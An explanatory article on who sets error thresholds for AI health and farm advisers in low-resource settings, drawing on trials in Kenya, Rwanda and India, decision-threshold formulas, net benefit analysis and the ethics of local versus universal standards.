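# Who decides when an AI adviser is good enough: error thresholds in health and farm advice in low-resource settings

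## Advice, errors and thresholds: the basic terms

An advisory system is software that recommends an action in one field, such as medical treatment or pest control, and leaves a person to act on it. Clinics, ministries and charities in poorer countries now offer such systems to clinicians, farmers and people who contact health helplines. Most recent ones use a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces answers in ordinary language. All of them make mistakes. Before each one went into use, someone judged its mistakes tolerable and so set a threshold for what was good enough, whether or not they wrote it down.

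The need is greatest in low-resource settings, places where qualified staff, tests, inputs or money are too scarce for people to get expert advice routinely. According to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their 2026 trial took place in Kenya, where much of the primary care is delivered by clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to ask. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, cite a projected global shortfall of roughly 10 million health workers by 2030 and note that a rural nurse might treat more than 70 patients a day.

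Farmers depend on extension workers, who are public farm advisers. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) report fewer than one worker per 750 farmers in India and one per 1,000 in Kenya, though their sources date from 2019 and 2012. *Making agriculture 'cool' again*, an undated article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, reports one officer per 1,500 farmers, compared with a recommended one per 400. In Ghana, the 30 officers who answered a survey for *Pezego-HITL* (2026) each supported 1,481 farmers on average. The spread was nearly twice the average, so a few officers probably support a very large number of farmers and most support far fewer. Farmers also use software for advice. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that one service, FarmerChat, has received more than 1.5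 million queries across four countries.

Headcounts don't measure the quality of the advice people get. According to the Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Clinic software is meant to improve a visit that is happening anyway, whereas a farm line or a helpline often reaches someone who would otherwise have had no expert advice that day.

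### Three cases and one path

The following three cases are invented, but each resembles systems now in use.

A clinical officer in Nairobi sees a three-year-old with a cough and a mild fever. She types her notes and enters an antibiotic. When she leaves the medication field, the software sends the notes to a language model, and a red box appears with a warning that the notes contain no vital signs and no evidence of a bacterial infection. She must acknowledge the warning before she can go on, but she can keep the prescription.

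A farmer in Bihar, in eastern India, finds holes in the leaves of her maize. She calls a phone service and describes the damage in Hindi. A few seconds later, a synthetic voice names a likely pest and recommends a pesticide and a dose.

A woman seven months pregnant writes to a WhatsApp helpline in Hindi typed in Roman letters. She says her head has ached since yesterday and her feet have swollen. The software has to classify her message as either a routine question or a possible sign of dangerously high blood pressure.

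All three follow the same path from question to consequence.

| Step | Clinical officer | Farmer | Pregnant woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Typed notes, measurements, draft prescription | Speech, which software turns into text and then into English | A short message, plus whatever the helpline has on file |
| Model output | A coloured alert with a reason | A spoken recommendation | A written answer, or an instruction to seek care |
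| Human decision | The officer accepts, adapts or ignores the alert | The farmer makes up her own mind | The woman makes up hers, perhaps with her family |
| Action | Treatment, test or referral | Buying and spraying a product | Going to hospital or staying at home |
| Outcome | The child recovers, or comes back sicker | The crop survives, or a season's income goes | Care in time, a wasted journey, or a dangerous delay |

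### Where an error enters, and who can catch it

Errors can arise before a question reaches the language model. Collis and colleagues trace a question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who wants to know when to plant. One model transcribes her Swahili and another translates it into English. The software classifies the question, fetches a weather forecast, and passes both to a language model, which combines them with planting advice from a stored library. The reply then goes back through translation and speech synthesis and reaches her in five to eight seconds. A mistake at the first step affects every later one. In Hindi, a farmer's pronunciation of "mushroom" was transcribed as a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes, and some spellings of the word for paddy were translated as "money". A farmer will notice an answer about mosquitoes, but she is much less likely to notice that an answer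 is about the wrong caterpillar.

Missing context does similar damage. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* that a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. They work with a WhatsApp service run by the non-profit Noora Health, whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month. In one of their test cases, a pregnant woman reported a blood pressure of 167. The software correctly extracted severe hypertension from her message but raised no alarm, because she was on file under general health and the relevant rule covered only high-risk pregnancies.

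Other errors arise in the model's output. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 consultations at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians there had used an early version of a tool called AI Consult. The reviewers found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 consultations. One output expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", into "female genital circumcision". Another flagged a blood oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

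The clinician has the next chance to catch a mistake but does not always catch it. The same reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and in 67 of these the advice appeared, wholly or partly, in the clinician's final notes. In 362 consultations, clinicians kept a risky plan although the software had offered helpful guidance. The figure of 67 may overstate how readily clinicians follow bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Some of those clinicians may have kept their own plan rather than followed the software.

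Good advice can also go unused. Collis and colleagues report a survey of more than 800 farmers who had used such services, in which half of those who had not applied the advice blamed a lack of money or available inputs. An error rate differs from a harm rate because bad advice does not always cause harm. Follow-up of the 115 Kenyan consultations found no patient who had been harmed.

Usually no clinician or adviser checks the output before it reaches the farmer or the pregnant woman. Some deployers (the bodies that provide a system to its users) do add this check. In the Ghanaian design, *Pezego-HITL*, extension officers edit each AI draft before the farmer sees it. The officers surveyed had noticed mistakes, or mismatches with local pesticide guidelines, in nearly half of cases. This is a rough figure from 30 people, but it suggests how often such problems might reach farmers if no officer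 checked the drafts. At Noora Health, the software only flags messages, and nurses and doctors make the final decisions. Both arrangements take up the time of health workers or extension officers, who are already in short supply.

When a chatbot replies directly to users, software has to catch problems. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal health chatbot in India that checks each message for danger signs before it generates an answer. An urgent message gets a fixed reply written by experts. This is one form of escalation, which means passing a case from the system to a human or to such a fixed reply. A second check runs on the generated answer. In tests, the second check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, so the first check alone would have missed most of them.

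The tolerable error rate depends partly on these arrangements. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, ties it to the setting, the severity of possible harm and the degree of human supervision. The study predicts that novices using a moderately accurate AI system would make errors in more than 25% of complex decisions, though the same system may suit experienced staff making simple ones. Nobody has yet confirmed that prediction with working nurses.

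### Missed cases, false alarms and severe errors

A system that sorts cases into urgent and not urgent can make two kinds of error. A missed case is an urgent case that the system fails to flag, and a false alarm is a non-urgent case that it flags. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of urgent cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged.

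Jha and colleagues tested their chatbot on 150 invented patients, each in three languages, for a total of 450 messages. In 270 of these, the patient needed care the same day or sooner. The chatbot escalated 239 of them and missed 31, a sensitivity of 88.5%. It wrongly escalated 24 of the other 180, a specificity of 86.7%.

On those figures, about nine in ten alarms were correct. But urgent cases made up 60% of the test, and a live helpline will normally receive a smaller share. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 messages are urgent and the system has the same sensitivity and specificity as in the test. It then catches about 89 of the urgent messages and raises 120 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

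An error count also ignores how serious each error is. Of the 31 missed messages, only four described an emergency that needed immediate care; the rest called for a visit the same day. Evaluators therefore often grade errors as well as count them. A severe error is one that could cause serious injury, death or the loss of a season's income. The protocol for a chatbot that prepares patients for colonoscopy, *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*, sets a response for each grade of error. A single critical error, meaning advice that could directly cause physical harm, leads to immediate suspension of the affected part of the chatbot. Major errors, which could spoil the bowel preparation, trigger an investigation when they reach 1% of audited sessions over two weeks. For minor errors, such as ambiguous wording, the limit is 5% in two consecutive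 reviews.

Grading matters most for free-form advice, where an error such as a wrong pesticide dose is neither a missed case nor a false alarm. A reviewer has to read the answer and judge what would happen if the farmer followed it.

### Two meanings of "good enough"

People use "good enough" for two thresholds. The acceptance threshold is the performance a system must reach for its deployer to release it or keep it in use. The operating threshold is the cut-off at which a running system raises an alert, refers a case or refuses to answer.

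King, Banks and colleagues (2026) propose an unusually explicit acceptance threshold in *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*. A team puts 100 relevant questions to its chatbot, and at least three experts review the answers. The chatbot passes if no more than 5% of the answers draw objections from two or more experts. The team then runs a similar test with 50 off-topic questions. Any reviewer can refer a serious safety problem to the project's leaders, whatever the overall score. The researchers tried this on a service in Utah that helps people stop smoking. The English version passed, with three objectionable answers in 100. Only 68 of the Spanish version's answers were acceptable, and the team held that version back. The researchers suggest 5% as a practical starting point and warn that clinical uses may need a stricter threshold.

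An acceptance threshold can also be a looser judgment. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how Penda Health decided to extend AI Consult. Its quality team had audited 100 cases from the first version and rated no output unsafe. For the second version, the team wrote acceptance criteria and tested the tool before it went live. Penda's leaders felt confident piloting the tool more widely because of the audit and because clinicians kept every final decision.

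The operating threshold of that second version determines which colour the clinician sees. Red forces her to stop and acknowledge the alert, yellow shows a bell that she may ignore, and green shows a tick. If red comes up too easily, clinicians start to dismiss it, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda set the threshold mainly through worked examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs always trigger red. Gaps in the patient's history triggered it too often in early tests, and Penda relaxed the threshold for them because full compliance would have changed its clinicians' routine too drastically.

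An operating threshold can be set in words instead of numbers. The instructions for sorting maternal health messages in *Script Gap* (2025) include the line "When in doubt between Emergency and Insufficient Information, prefer Emergency." Noora Health's newer system uses written rules, such as one that counts reduced movement of the baby as an emergency from the second trimester but not in the first.

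Changing one threshold can affect whether the system meets the other. If a helpline lowers the threshold for treating a case as an emergency, the same software will miss fewer urgent cases but send more healthy women to hospital. It may then pass an acceptance test that it failed the week before, or fail one that it passed. Jagga and colleagues call the balance between missed cases and unnecessary referrals a clinical judgement. Their clinicians have added 48 rules since the new system went live in June 2026, and they can do so without repeating the full evaluation. They can therefore repair a dangerous gap quickly, but the system now running differs slightly from the one that was tested, and the deployer has to rely on nurses' corrections to notice if a new rule does harm.

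Residual harm is the harm that a system's errors cause after it has passed an acceptance test. If a helpline must reach 90% sensitivity and receives 1,000 urgent messages a month, it can miss 100 of them every month and still meet its standard. False alarms add to residual harm through anxiety, wasted fares and pressure on crowded hospitals. King and colleagues state that a pass does not show a system to be free of risk or error.

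### The parties who might set a threshold

Many bodies can have a say in a single project. In the Kenyan trial, OpenAI was the model vendor, the company that supplies the underlying language model. EasyClinic, the developer of the medical records software, and Penda Health, the deployer, built the tool into that software. The Gates Foundation was the funder, and the health organisation PATH was the sponsor. An ethics committee at Amref Health Africa, two county governments and a national research commission approved the trial. A safety board could recommend stopping it. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, the medical device regulator, concluded that the tool lay outside its remit. The Ministry of Health had approved Penda's earlier study.

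Farm services and helplines involve different parties. The Gates Foundation also paid for the farm services that Collis and colleagues describe. GIZ, a German development agency, ran the programme, and five groups of companies, charities and research institutes built the systems. For the Indian chatbot, clinical and public health experts from the partner organisations helped to shape the criteria the researchers used to judge it. The decisions each party may lawfully make vary by country and field.

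Users can also change a threshold, at least when the deployer consults them. Penda adjusted its alerts after surveys, online discussions and visits to watch clinicians at work. These users were clinical officers, and their patients never saw the screen.

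## How a threshold weighs one error against another, and against doing without

Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case. Doctors and entomologists wrote formulas for this kind of choice decades before language models existed. Someone still has to supply the weights, but the formulas show how far a threshold moves when the weights change.

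### When to treat

Suppose a clinician has to decide whether to treat a child who may have bacterial pneumonia, and she has no further test to order. In 1975 two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, published a method for calculating the probability of disease above which she should treat. The derivation here follows *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). Each of the four possible outcomes has a value, or utility.

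| | Child has the disease | Child does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician treats | U1 | U2 |
| Clinician does not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treating a child who needs it is B = U1 − U3. The harm of treating a child who doesn't is H = U4 − U2. If p is the probability of disease, the expected value of treating is p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2, and the expected value of not treating is p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4. Treating is better when p·B is larger than (1 − p)·H, which rearranges to:

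p > H / (H + B)

Only the ratio of B to H matters. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

Using invented numbers, suppose an antibiotic does the three-year-old in Nairobi 18 points of good if he has bacterial pneumonia, and 2 points of harm, through side effects and expense, if he doesn't. The threshold for treating him is then 2/(2 + 18), or a 10% chance of pneumonia. The clinical officer puts his chance at 15%, so she should treat him.

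His mother lives half a day's journey from the clinic and can't easily bring him back if he gets worse, so treating a real pneumonia today is worth 38 points to her. Her threshold is 2/40, or 5%. The clinic's managers are running short of the drug and worry about antibiotic resistance, so they put the harm of a needless course at 6 points, which gives a threshold of 6/24, or 25%. At a 15% chance of pneumonia, the mother would want the antibiotic and the managers would want to hold it back, even though they agree on how likely the child is to be ill. Having to pay for the drug with the week's food money would raise H for the mother too, so patients don't always have the lower threshold.

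Djulbegovic and colleagues rewrite the formula in quantities that a trial can measure, with an extra term for the patient's priorities:

threshold = (RV × Hrx) / (RRR × M)

M is the risk of a bad outcome in a patient who has the disease and gets no treatment. RRR, the relative risk reduction, is the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. Hrx is the risk that the treatment does harm, and RV is how bad the patient thinks that harm is, relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose 25% of untreated children with the disease become dangerously ill, the drug prevents 80% of these cases, and 1% of the children who take it have a serious reaction. If the parents consider the two harms equally bad, the threshold is 0.01/(0.8 × 0.25), or 5%. If they think the reaction is twice as bad, the threshold is 10%.

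The classic formula fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot in someone who has already had one, because it counts the clot in both the probability and the utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead treat the underlying condition as certain and compare the risk of the event with Hrx/RRR. With the numbers above and equal weights, that threshold is 1.25% instead of 5%. Developers of a system that estimates the chance of "an emergency" therefore need to specify whether they mean a condition or its outcome.

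*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds, both probabilities of disease, for a clinician who can order a test. She should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Like a test, an advisory system is useful only if its advice can change whether she treats, so a weak system adds little when she is already nearly sure.

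The model is not widely used in clinics. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its calculated thresholds have often looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. One explanation is that people don't simply maximise expected utility, and may, for instance, give extra weight to decisions they would regret. The formulas are more practical for software designers, who must set a cut-off in advance for thousands of cases.

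### When to spray

Entomologists faced a similar problem with insecticides. In 1959, Stern and colleagues, who were concerned about excessive spraying, proposed that farmers should tolerate pests until they reach the economic injury level, the lowest density at which the damage justifies the cost of control. Pedigo, Hutchins and Higley (1986), in *Economic Injury Levels in Theory and Practice*, give the formula as:

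EIL = C / (V × I × D × K)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value for a maize field |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of control | 1,800 rupees per hectare |
| V | Value of the crop | 20 rupees per kilogram |
| I | Injury caused by a given density of pests | 0.5% of leaf area for each caterpillar per 100 plants |
| D | Crop lost for each unit of injury | 20 kg per hectare for each 1% of leaf area |
| K | Share of the injury that control prevents | 0.75 |

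With these values, the level is 1,800/(20 × 0.5 × 20 × 0.75), or 12 caterpillars per 100 plants. At that density, the farmer would lose 2,400 rupees' worth of maize per hectare without spraying. Spraying would save three-quarters of that, or 1,800 rupees, which is what the spray costs.

The weights matter as much here as in the clinic. A farmer who has to borrow for the pesticide and repays 2,700 rupees should wait until she finds 18 caterpillars. If she has the cash, but her family eats the maize and would have to buy more at 30 rupees a kilogram, she should spray at 8. (Pedigo and colleagues suggest a similar approach for fodder crops with no market price, valuing them at the cost of a substitute.) A pesticide seller may assume the product works as well as it does under ideal conditions. If he puts K at 0.95, the level falls to about 9.5. He also earns his margin whether or not the field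 needed spraying, so a sale pays off for him at a level close to zero.

| Whose weights | What changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officer | Starting values | Treat above 10% |
| Child's mother | B rises from 18 to 38 | Treat above 5% |
| Clinic managers | H rises from 2 to 6 | Treat above 25% |
| Farmer with cash | Starting values | Spray at 12 caterpillars |
| Farmer who borrows | C rises from 1,800 to 2,700 | Spray at 18 |
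| Farmer who eats her crop | V rises from 20 to 30 | Spray at 8 |
| Pesticide seller | K rises from 0.75 to 0.95 | Spray at about 9.5 |

Some of the costs of pesticide use fall on people other than the farmer. Critics of the original formula, as Pedigo and colleagues acknowledge, pointed out that it omits pesticide residues, insects' resistance to pesticides, effects on neighbouring fields and damage to health. Higley and Wintersteen (1992), in *A novel approach to environmental risk assessment of pesticides*, tried to include environmental costs by surveying crop farmers in four US states to put a money value on avoiding environmental risks. They built the results into the injury level and concluded that farmers who used the adjusted levels could cut their pesticide use dramatically. In the maize example, an environmental cost of 900 rupees per hectare would raise the level from 12 caterpillars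 to 18.

The formula can also account for wrong diagnoses. If an app names the wrong pest and the farmer buys a product that doesn't kill the real one, K is zero and no number of caterpillars justifies the expense. Suppose the app is right 80% of the time and a wrong answer always leads to a useless spray. The average K falls from 0.75 to 0.6, and the level rises from 12 to 15. A farmer with a less reliable adviser should therefore put up with more pests before she pays for treatment.

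Farmers need to act before the pests reach the break-even point, so advisers publish a lower figure, the economic threshold (Seiter, 2018, *Integrated Pest Management*). For the soybean aphid, the economic injury level is 674 aphids per plant and the recommended threshold is 250, which gives farmers about a week's notice. The aphid threshold is based on research into how fast aphids multiply. For less predictable pests, advisers often use an arbitrary percentage of the injury level or estimate a threshold from experience. Using any of these thresholds requires someone to count the pests. The farmer in Bihar told the phone service about holes in her leaves, and if it replies with a product and a dose, it does so without establishing whether she should spray at all.

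### Putting both kinds of error on one scale

The treatment threshold applies to one patient at a time. To judge a whole system, an evaluator has to add up its hits and its false alarms in the same unit. Decision curve analysis, a method that dates from 2006, does this with a figure called net benefit. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as:

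net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. The weight w is the odds at the threshold probability, so a threshold of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, and so in effect treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In an earlier article, *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), the same researchers call this ratio an exchange rate and describe it as a clinical judgment.

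If we again assume that 100 in every 1,000 messages are urgent, the maternal health chatbot that Jha and colleagues tested catches 89 of them and raises 120 false alarms. At an exchange rate of nine false alarms to one hit, the false alarms cancel out about 13 of the hits. The net benefit is about 0.075, the same as for a system that caught 75 urgent cases per 1,000 messages and raised no false alarms. At the same exchange rate, sending everyone to hospital and sending no one both have a net benefit of zero.

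If a missed emergency is more than about 68 times as bad as a wasted journey, the charity would do better to switch off the classifier and tell every woman to seek care. A ratio of 68 may be reasonable when a missed emergency might end in a fatal seizure and a wasted journey costs a bus fare. It looks less reasonable if the hospital is already full and extra visits delay treatment for other women.

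The people involved don't have to agree on an exact ratio. Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and choosing the system that does best across that range. On the assumptions above, the chatbot beats both referring everyone and referring no one as long as a miss is between about 1.4 and 68 times as bad as a false alarm, so people with quite different priorities could all support it. The basic calculation leaves out the time and trouble of running the system and counts every hit as equally valuable. The two policies used for comparison may also be very different from what happens now.

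### Whether science can supply the threshold

No experiment can establish that a missed cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how far science itself depends on such judgements. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid them. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people would demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

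Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Customary statistical cut-offs don't remove this risk. Rudner quoted a textbook passage according to which levels such as 1% and 5% had become established in practice "without any rigid theoretical justification". The 5% limit that King and colleagues proposed for chatbot answers is a similar rule of thumb.

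Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can assign probabilities to hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting them, and leave other people to decide what to do. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but too low to inoculate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the buyer will use the vaccine. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so has still judged the evidence good enough.

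*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a more practical reason than Rudner's to doubt that scientists can hand over neutral probabilities. Long before they report a probability, scientists make choices when they pick a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Each choice can be wrong, and the people who receive the final figure never see it. Douglas's examples come from animal studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. Tests of advisory systems involve similar choices. Before Jha and colleagues could calculate a sensitivity of 88.5%, someone had to decide that a patient who needs care the same day counts as urgent. A stricter definition would have produced a different figure from the same answers.

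The dispute continues. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that scientists can set standards of evidence without appealing to social values, and that doing so would encourage wishful thinking. But they separate scientific conclusions from practical decisions, and releasing an advisory system is a practical decision. Rudner and Jeffrey agree that whoever makes a practical decision has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Their disagreement does not settle who should choose the weights.

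Jeffrey's division of labour might suit a clinician, who can read "15% likely" and apply her own threshold. It suits a helpline less well, because the software has to either send the pregnant woman to hospital or not. Jeffrey saw this difficulty himself, noting that a skater who doubts the ice can't arrange to fall in only part way. Publishing the error rates doesn't always help either. In *Medical AI, inductive risk and the communication of uncertainty*, Birch discusses software that looks for signs of responsiveness in the brain activity of patients who don't outwardly respond to commands. Many of its positive findings are false. Birch argues that simply telling families how many doesn't solve the problem, partly because the figure may confuse them.

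### Local practice or one standard everywhere

Even with agreed weights, an evaluator needs a comparator to judge the system against. It might be no advice, the advice people now get, the best advice available or a fixed standard, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose local advice is right 50% of the time, a new system is right 80% of the time, and the regulator requires 90%. The system falls short of the standard, so people keep using local advice and get 300 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the system would have given them. This is the basic case for asking only whether a system is better than what people have now.

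Medical researchers argued bitterly over a similar choice in 1997. Three years earlier, a trial in the United States and France had shown that the drug zidovudine cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25% to 8%. The treatment cost around $800 for each mother and baby and required an intravenous drip during labour, so most poor countries could not provide it. Researchers in those countries began to test shorter, cheaper courses, and many of the trials gave women in the control group a placebo.

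Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. They counted 16 in developing countries and found that 15 did not give antiretroviral drugs to all the women. They argued that hundreds of babies would catch HIV needlessly, and wanted researchers to compare the short courses with the full treatment, as one team in Thailand was doing. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, agreed. She argued that researchers owe participants everywhere the same care, and that lowering the standard to match local conditions invites researchers to exploit people who have no other access to treatment. She compared the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left poor Black men with syphilis untreated.

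Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two US health agencies that funded many of the trials, defended them in the same journal. They argued that health ministries needed to know whether a short course was better than what women were getting, which was usually nothing. If a trial compared the short course only with the full treatment and it did worse, the ministries still wouldn't know whether it was better than nothing. They also pointed out that local scientists and ethics committees had supported the studies. In early 1998 a placebo-controlled trial in Thailand showed that a short course halved transmission, and the main sponsors stopped using placebos. Both sides could cite the trial, since it had quickly shown what the ministries needed to know but had left women in its placebo group without a drug that worked.

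The parallel with advisory systems is imperfect, because the HIV researchers could have given zidovudine to the women in their trials, while a charity that runs a chatbot usually can't give every caller a doctor. Much depends on what the deployer could have provided instead. A charity that could afford to have nurses check urgent messages, but doesn't, is closer to the position Angell criticised than a charity that has no nurses is.

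There are other reasons to want one standard everywhere. A missed case of severe high blood pressure is as dangerous in Bihar as in Boston. If a system only has to beat local care, the test is easiest to pass where the government has neglected its clinics most, and a developer has little reason to improve a product that already passes. Defenders of the comparison with local care reply that a strict standard protects people only if something better is available when a system fails it. A patient in Boston can see a doctor instead, but many callers in Bihar can't, so a ban may leave them with no advice.

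"Local" is also ambiguous, as the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2000. The local standard of care might be what people actually receive or what experts believe would be effective for them in their circumstances. National treatment guidelines often come close to the second meaning. A system held to them would have to do better than an understaffed clinic, but would not have to match a teaching hospital in a rich country.

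### Three problems with "better than nothing"

Supporters of a new system often compare it with no advice at all. This is the easiest alternative to beat, and the comparison can mislead in several ways.

A system may draw people away from better care. For example, among 100 women with urgent symptoms and no chatbot, 30 might reach a nurse who recognises 95% of emergencies, while the other 70 rely on their own judgement and 40% of them seek care in time. About 57 of the 100 get help. If all of them instead use a chatbot that catches 85% of emergencies, and follow its advice, 85 get help. That is a large gain overall, but the women who would have seen the nurse are slightly worse off. If more than about 82 of the 100 would have reached her, the chatbot does harm overall. Nurses may be too scarce for this to happen often in a remote district, but a phone service also attracts people in towns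 who have other options, and a ministry might treat the chatbot as a reason to hire fewer nurses. A deployer can check whether the chatbot is replacing better care by asking users what they would otherwise have done.

An AI adviser may also harm people who would have been safe without it. In their safety review of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues found 118 consultations in which the clinician had fully corrected a risk in the original notes, and 67 in which potentially harmful advice entered the final notes. Comparing the counts alone favours the tool, but these were different patients, and the errors may not have been equally serious. Many people also think it is worse to cause an injury than to fail to prevent one, and net benefit does not account for that difference.

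The usual reply is that medicine routinely accepts this trade. Doctors recommend a vaccine that may injure a few people who would never have caught the disease, because it improves each person's chances. This reasoning works when nobody can tell in advance who will be harmed. It is weaker when a system makes most of its mistakes in one language or among one group of patients, since those people may be worse off even if the average improves.

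Finally, the deployer may not know how good existing care is, and may assume that care in a poor district is bad and that any competent software will improve on it. In a randomised trial, such as the one Agweyu and colleagues ran in 16 Kenyan clinics, the control group provides the baseline, but most deployers don't have a trial to rely on.

### Measuring the care people now get

One way to measure existing care is to send standardised patients, local people trained to describe the same symptoms to every provider they visit, without the providers knowing they are actors. Jishnu Das and colleagues used this method for tuberculosis in Delhi in 2015 and found that providers managed the case correctly in 21% of 250 visits. Manoj Mohanan and colleagues, also in 2015, compared what health providers in rural Bihar said they would do with what they did. Given a description of a child with diarrhoea,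 72% said they would prescribe oral rehydration salts, the standard treatment, but 17% prescribed them when an actor came in and described such a child.

Those figures suggest that the baseline can be very low and that written tests can make it look much better than it is. The method has limits, since an actor can't fake a swollen leg or bring a sick baby, and results from Delhi or Bihar may not apply elsewhere.

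The most detailed recent comparison of language models with local clinicians comes from Rwanda and uses written answers. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked 101 community health workers in four districts to record questions about typical patients. These workers have narrow training and often provide a patient's first care. They submitted 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, and nurses accepted 5,609. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then wrote or dictated answers, and five language models answered the same questions. Senior doctors scored the answers to a random sample of questions on 11 criteria, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Removing 18 questions on which the scorers couldn't agree left 506.

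| | Result |
|---|---|
| Best two models, average over all criteria | 4.49 and 4.48 out of 5 |
| Lead of the best model, Gemini-2, over general practitioners | 0.83 points on average, between 0.38 and 1.10 on each criterion |
| General practitioners' score for avoiding important omissions | 3.38 |
| General practitioners' score for avoiding irrelevant content | 4.02 |
| Average fall in models' scores in Kinyarwanda | 0.15 points |
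| Cost of an answer from a general practitioner | $5.43 |
| Cost of an answer from a model, in English | $0.0035 |

All five models beat the clinicians in English, and four also did in Kinyarwanda, where the fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the gap may now be wider.

The clinicians are an imperfect comparator, though, because they were simulating a telephone advice service that did not exist. Their answers don't represent the advice health workers now get or the care a patient would get from a doctor in person. For a worker who currently has nobody to ask, the clinicians' answers are a higher standard than existing care, and the models exceeded it. The study can't show whether the models would do better than a nurse who can examine the patient or ask a follow-up question. Rutunda and colleagues note that the scorers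 seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, which probably explains part of the clinicians' low score for omissions. The researchers paid the clinicians for each answer, which may have encouraged short ones.

The questions were also cleaner than those a live service would receive. Nurses had rejected more than a fifth of the recordings because they were inaudible, incomplete or badly organised, and linguists had corrected the transcripts and translations. The linguists left only 586 of the first 2,784 machine translations unchanged, though they had far less to correct after the team switched to GPT-4o for translation. The average score of 4.49 out of 5 also doesn't give an error rate, because a model could get it with uniformly good answers or with excellent answers and an occasional dangerous one.

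Somebody has to keep reading the answers after launch to find the dangerous ones. The Rwandan team paid its scorers $9.17 for each assessment. The team estimates that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of the country's 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

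## How the error rate is measured before launch

Before launch, a deployer can only estimate how often users will meet errors. It does this by putting a sample of questions to the system and asking people to judge the replies. The estimate depends on the system, but also on who wrote the questions and what the judges count as an error.

### One test, step by step

The procedure that King and colleagues propose is worth following closely because it ends in a yes or a no. The Utah team had built its chatbot on the model GPT-4o to steer smokers towards the state's quitting services, had tried to provoke it into bad answers, and liked the results. The project's leaders still wanted a concrete benchmark before patients used it. The test runs as follows:

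1. A language model from a different company lists 25 topics that users might raise. The Utah team used Claude, because there is some evidence that models judge their own output too kindly.
2. The same model writes four questions on each topic, and experts replace any that look unrealistic or redundant.
3. The team shuffles the 100 questions and enters them in batches of no more than ten, so that earlier exchanges can affect later replies.
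4. At least three experts independently mark each reply as problematic or not. At least one of them must have had no part in building the chatbot.
5. The team calculates how well the experts agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and looks for at least 0.80. It then counts the replies that two or more experts marked. If there are more than five, the chatbot fails.
6. The team repeats the exercise with 50 off-topic questions, which the chatbot should decline to answer. Here the limit is two problematic replies.

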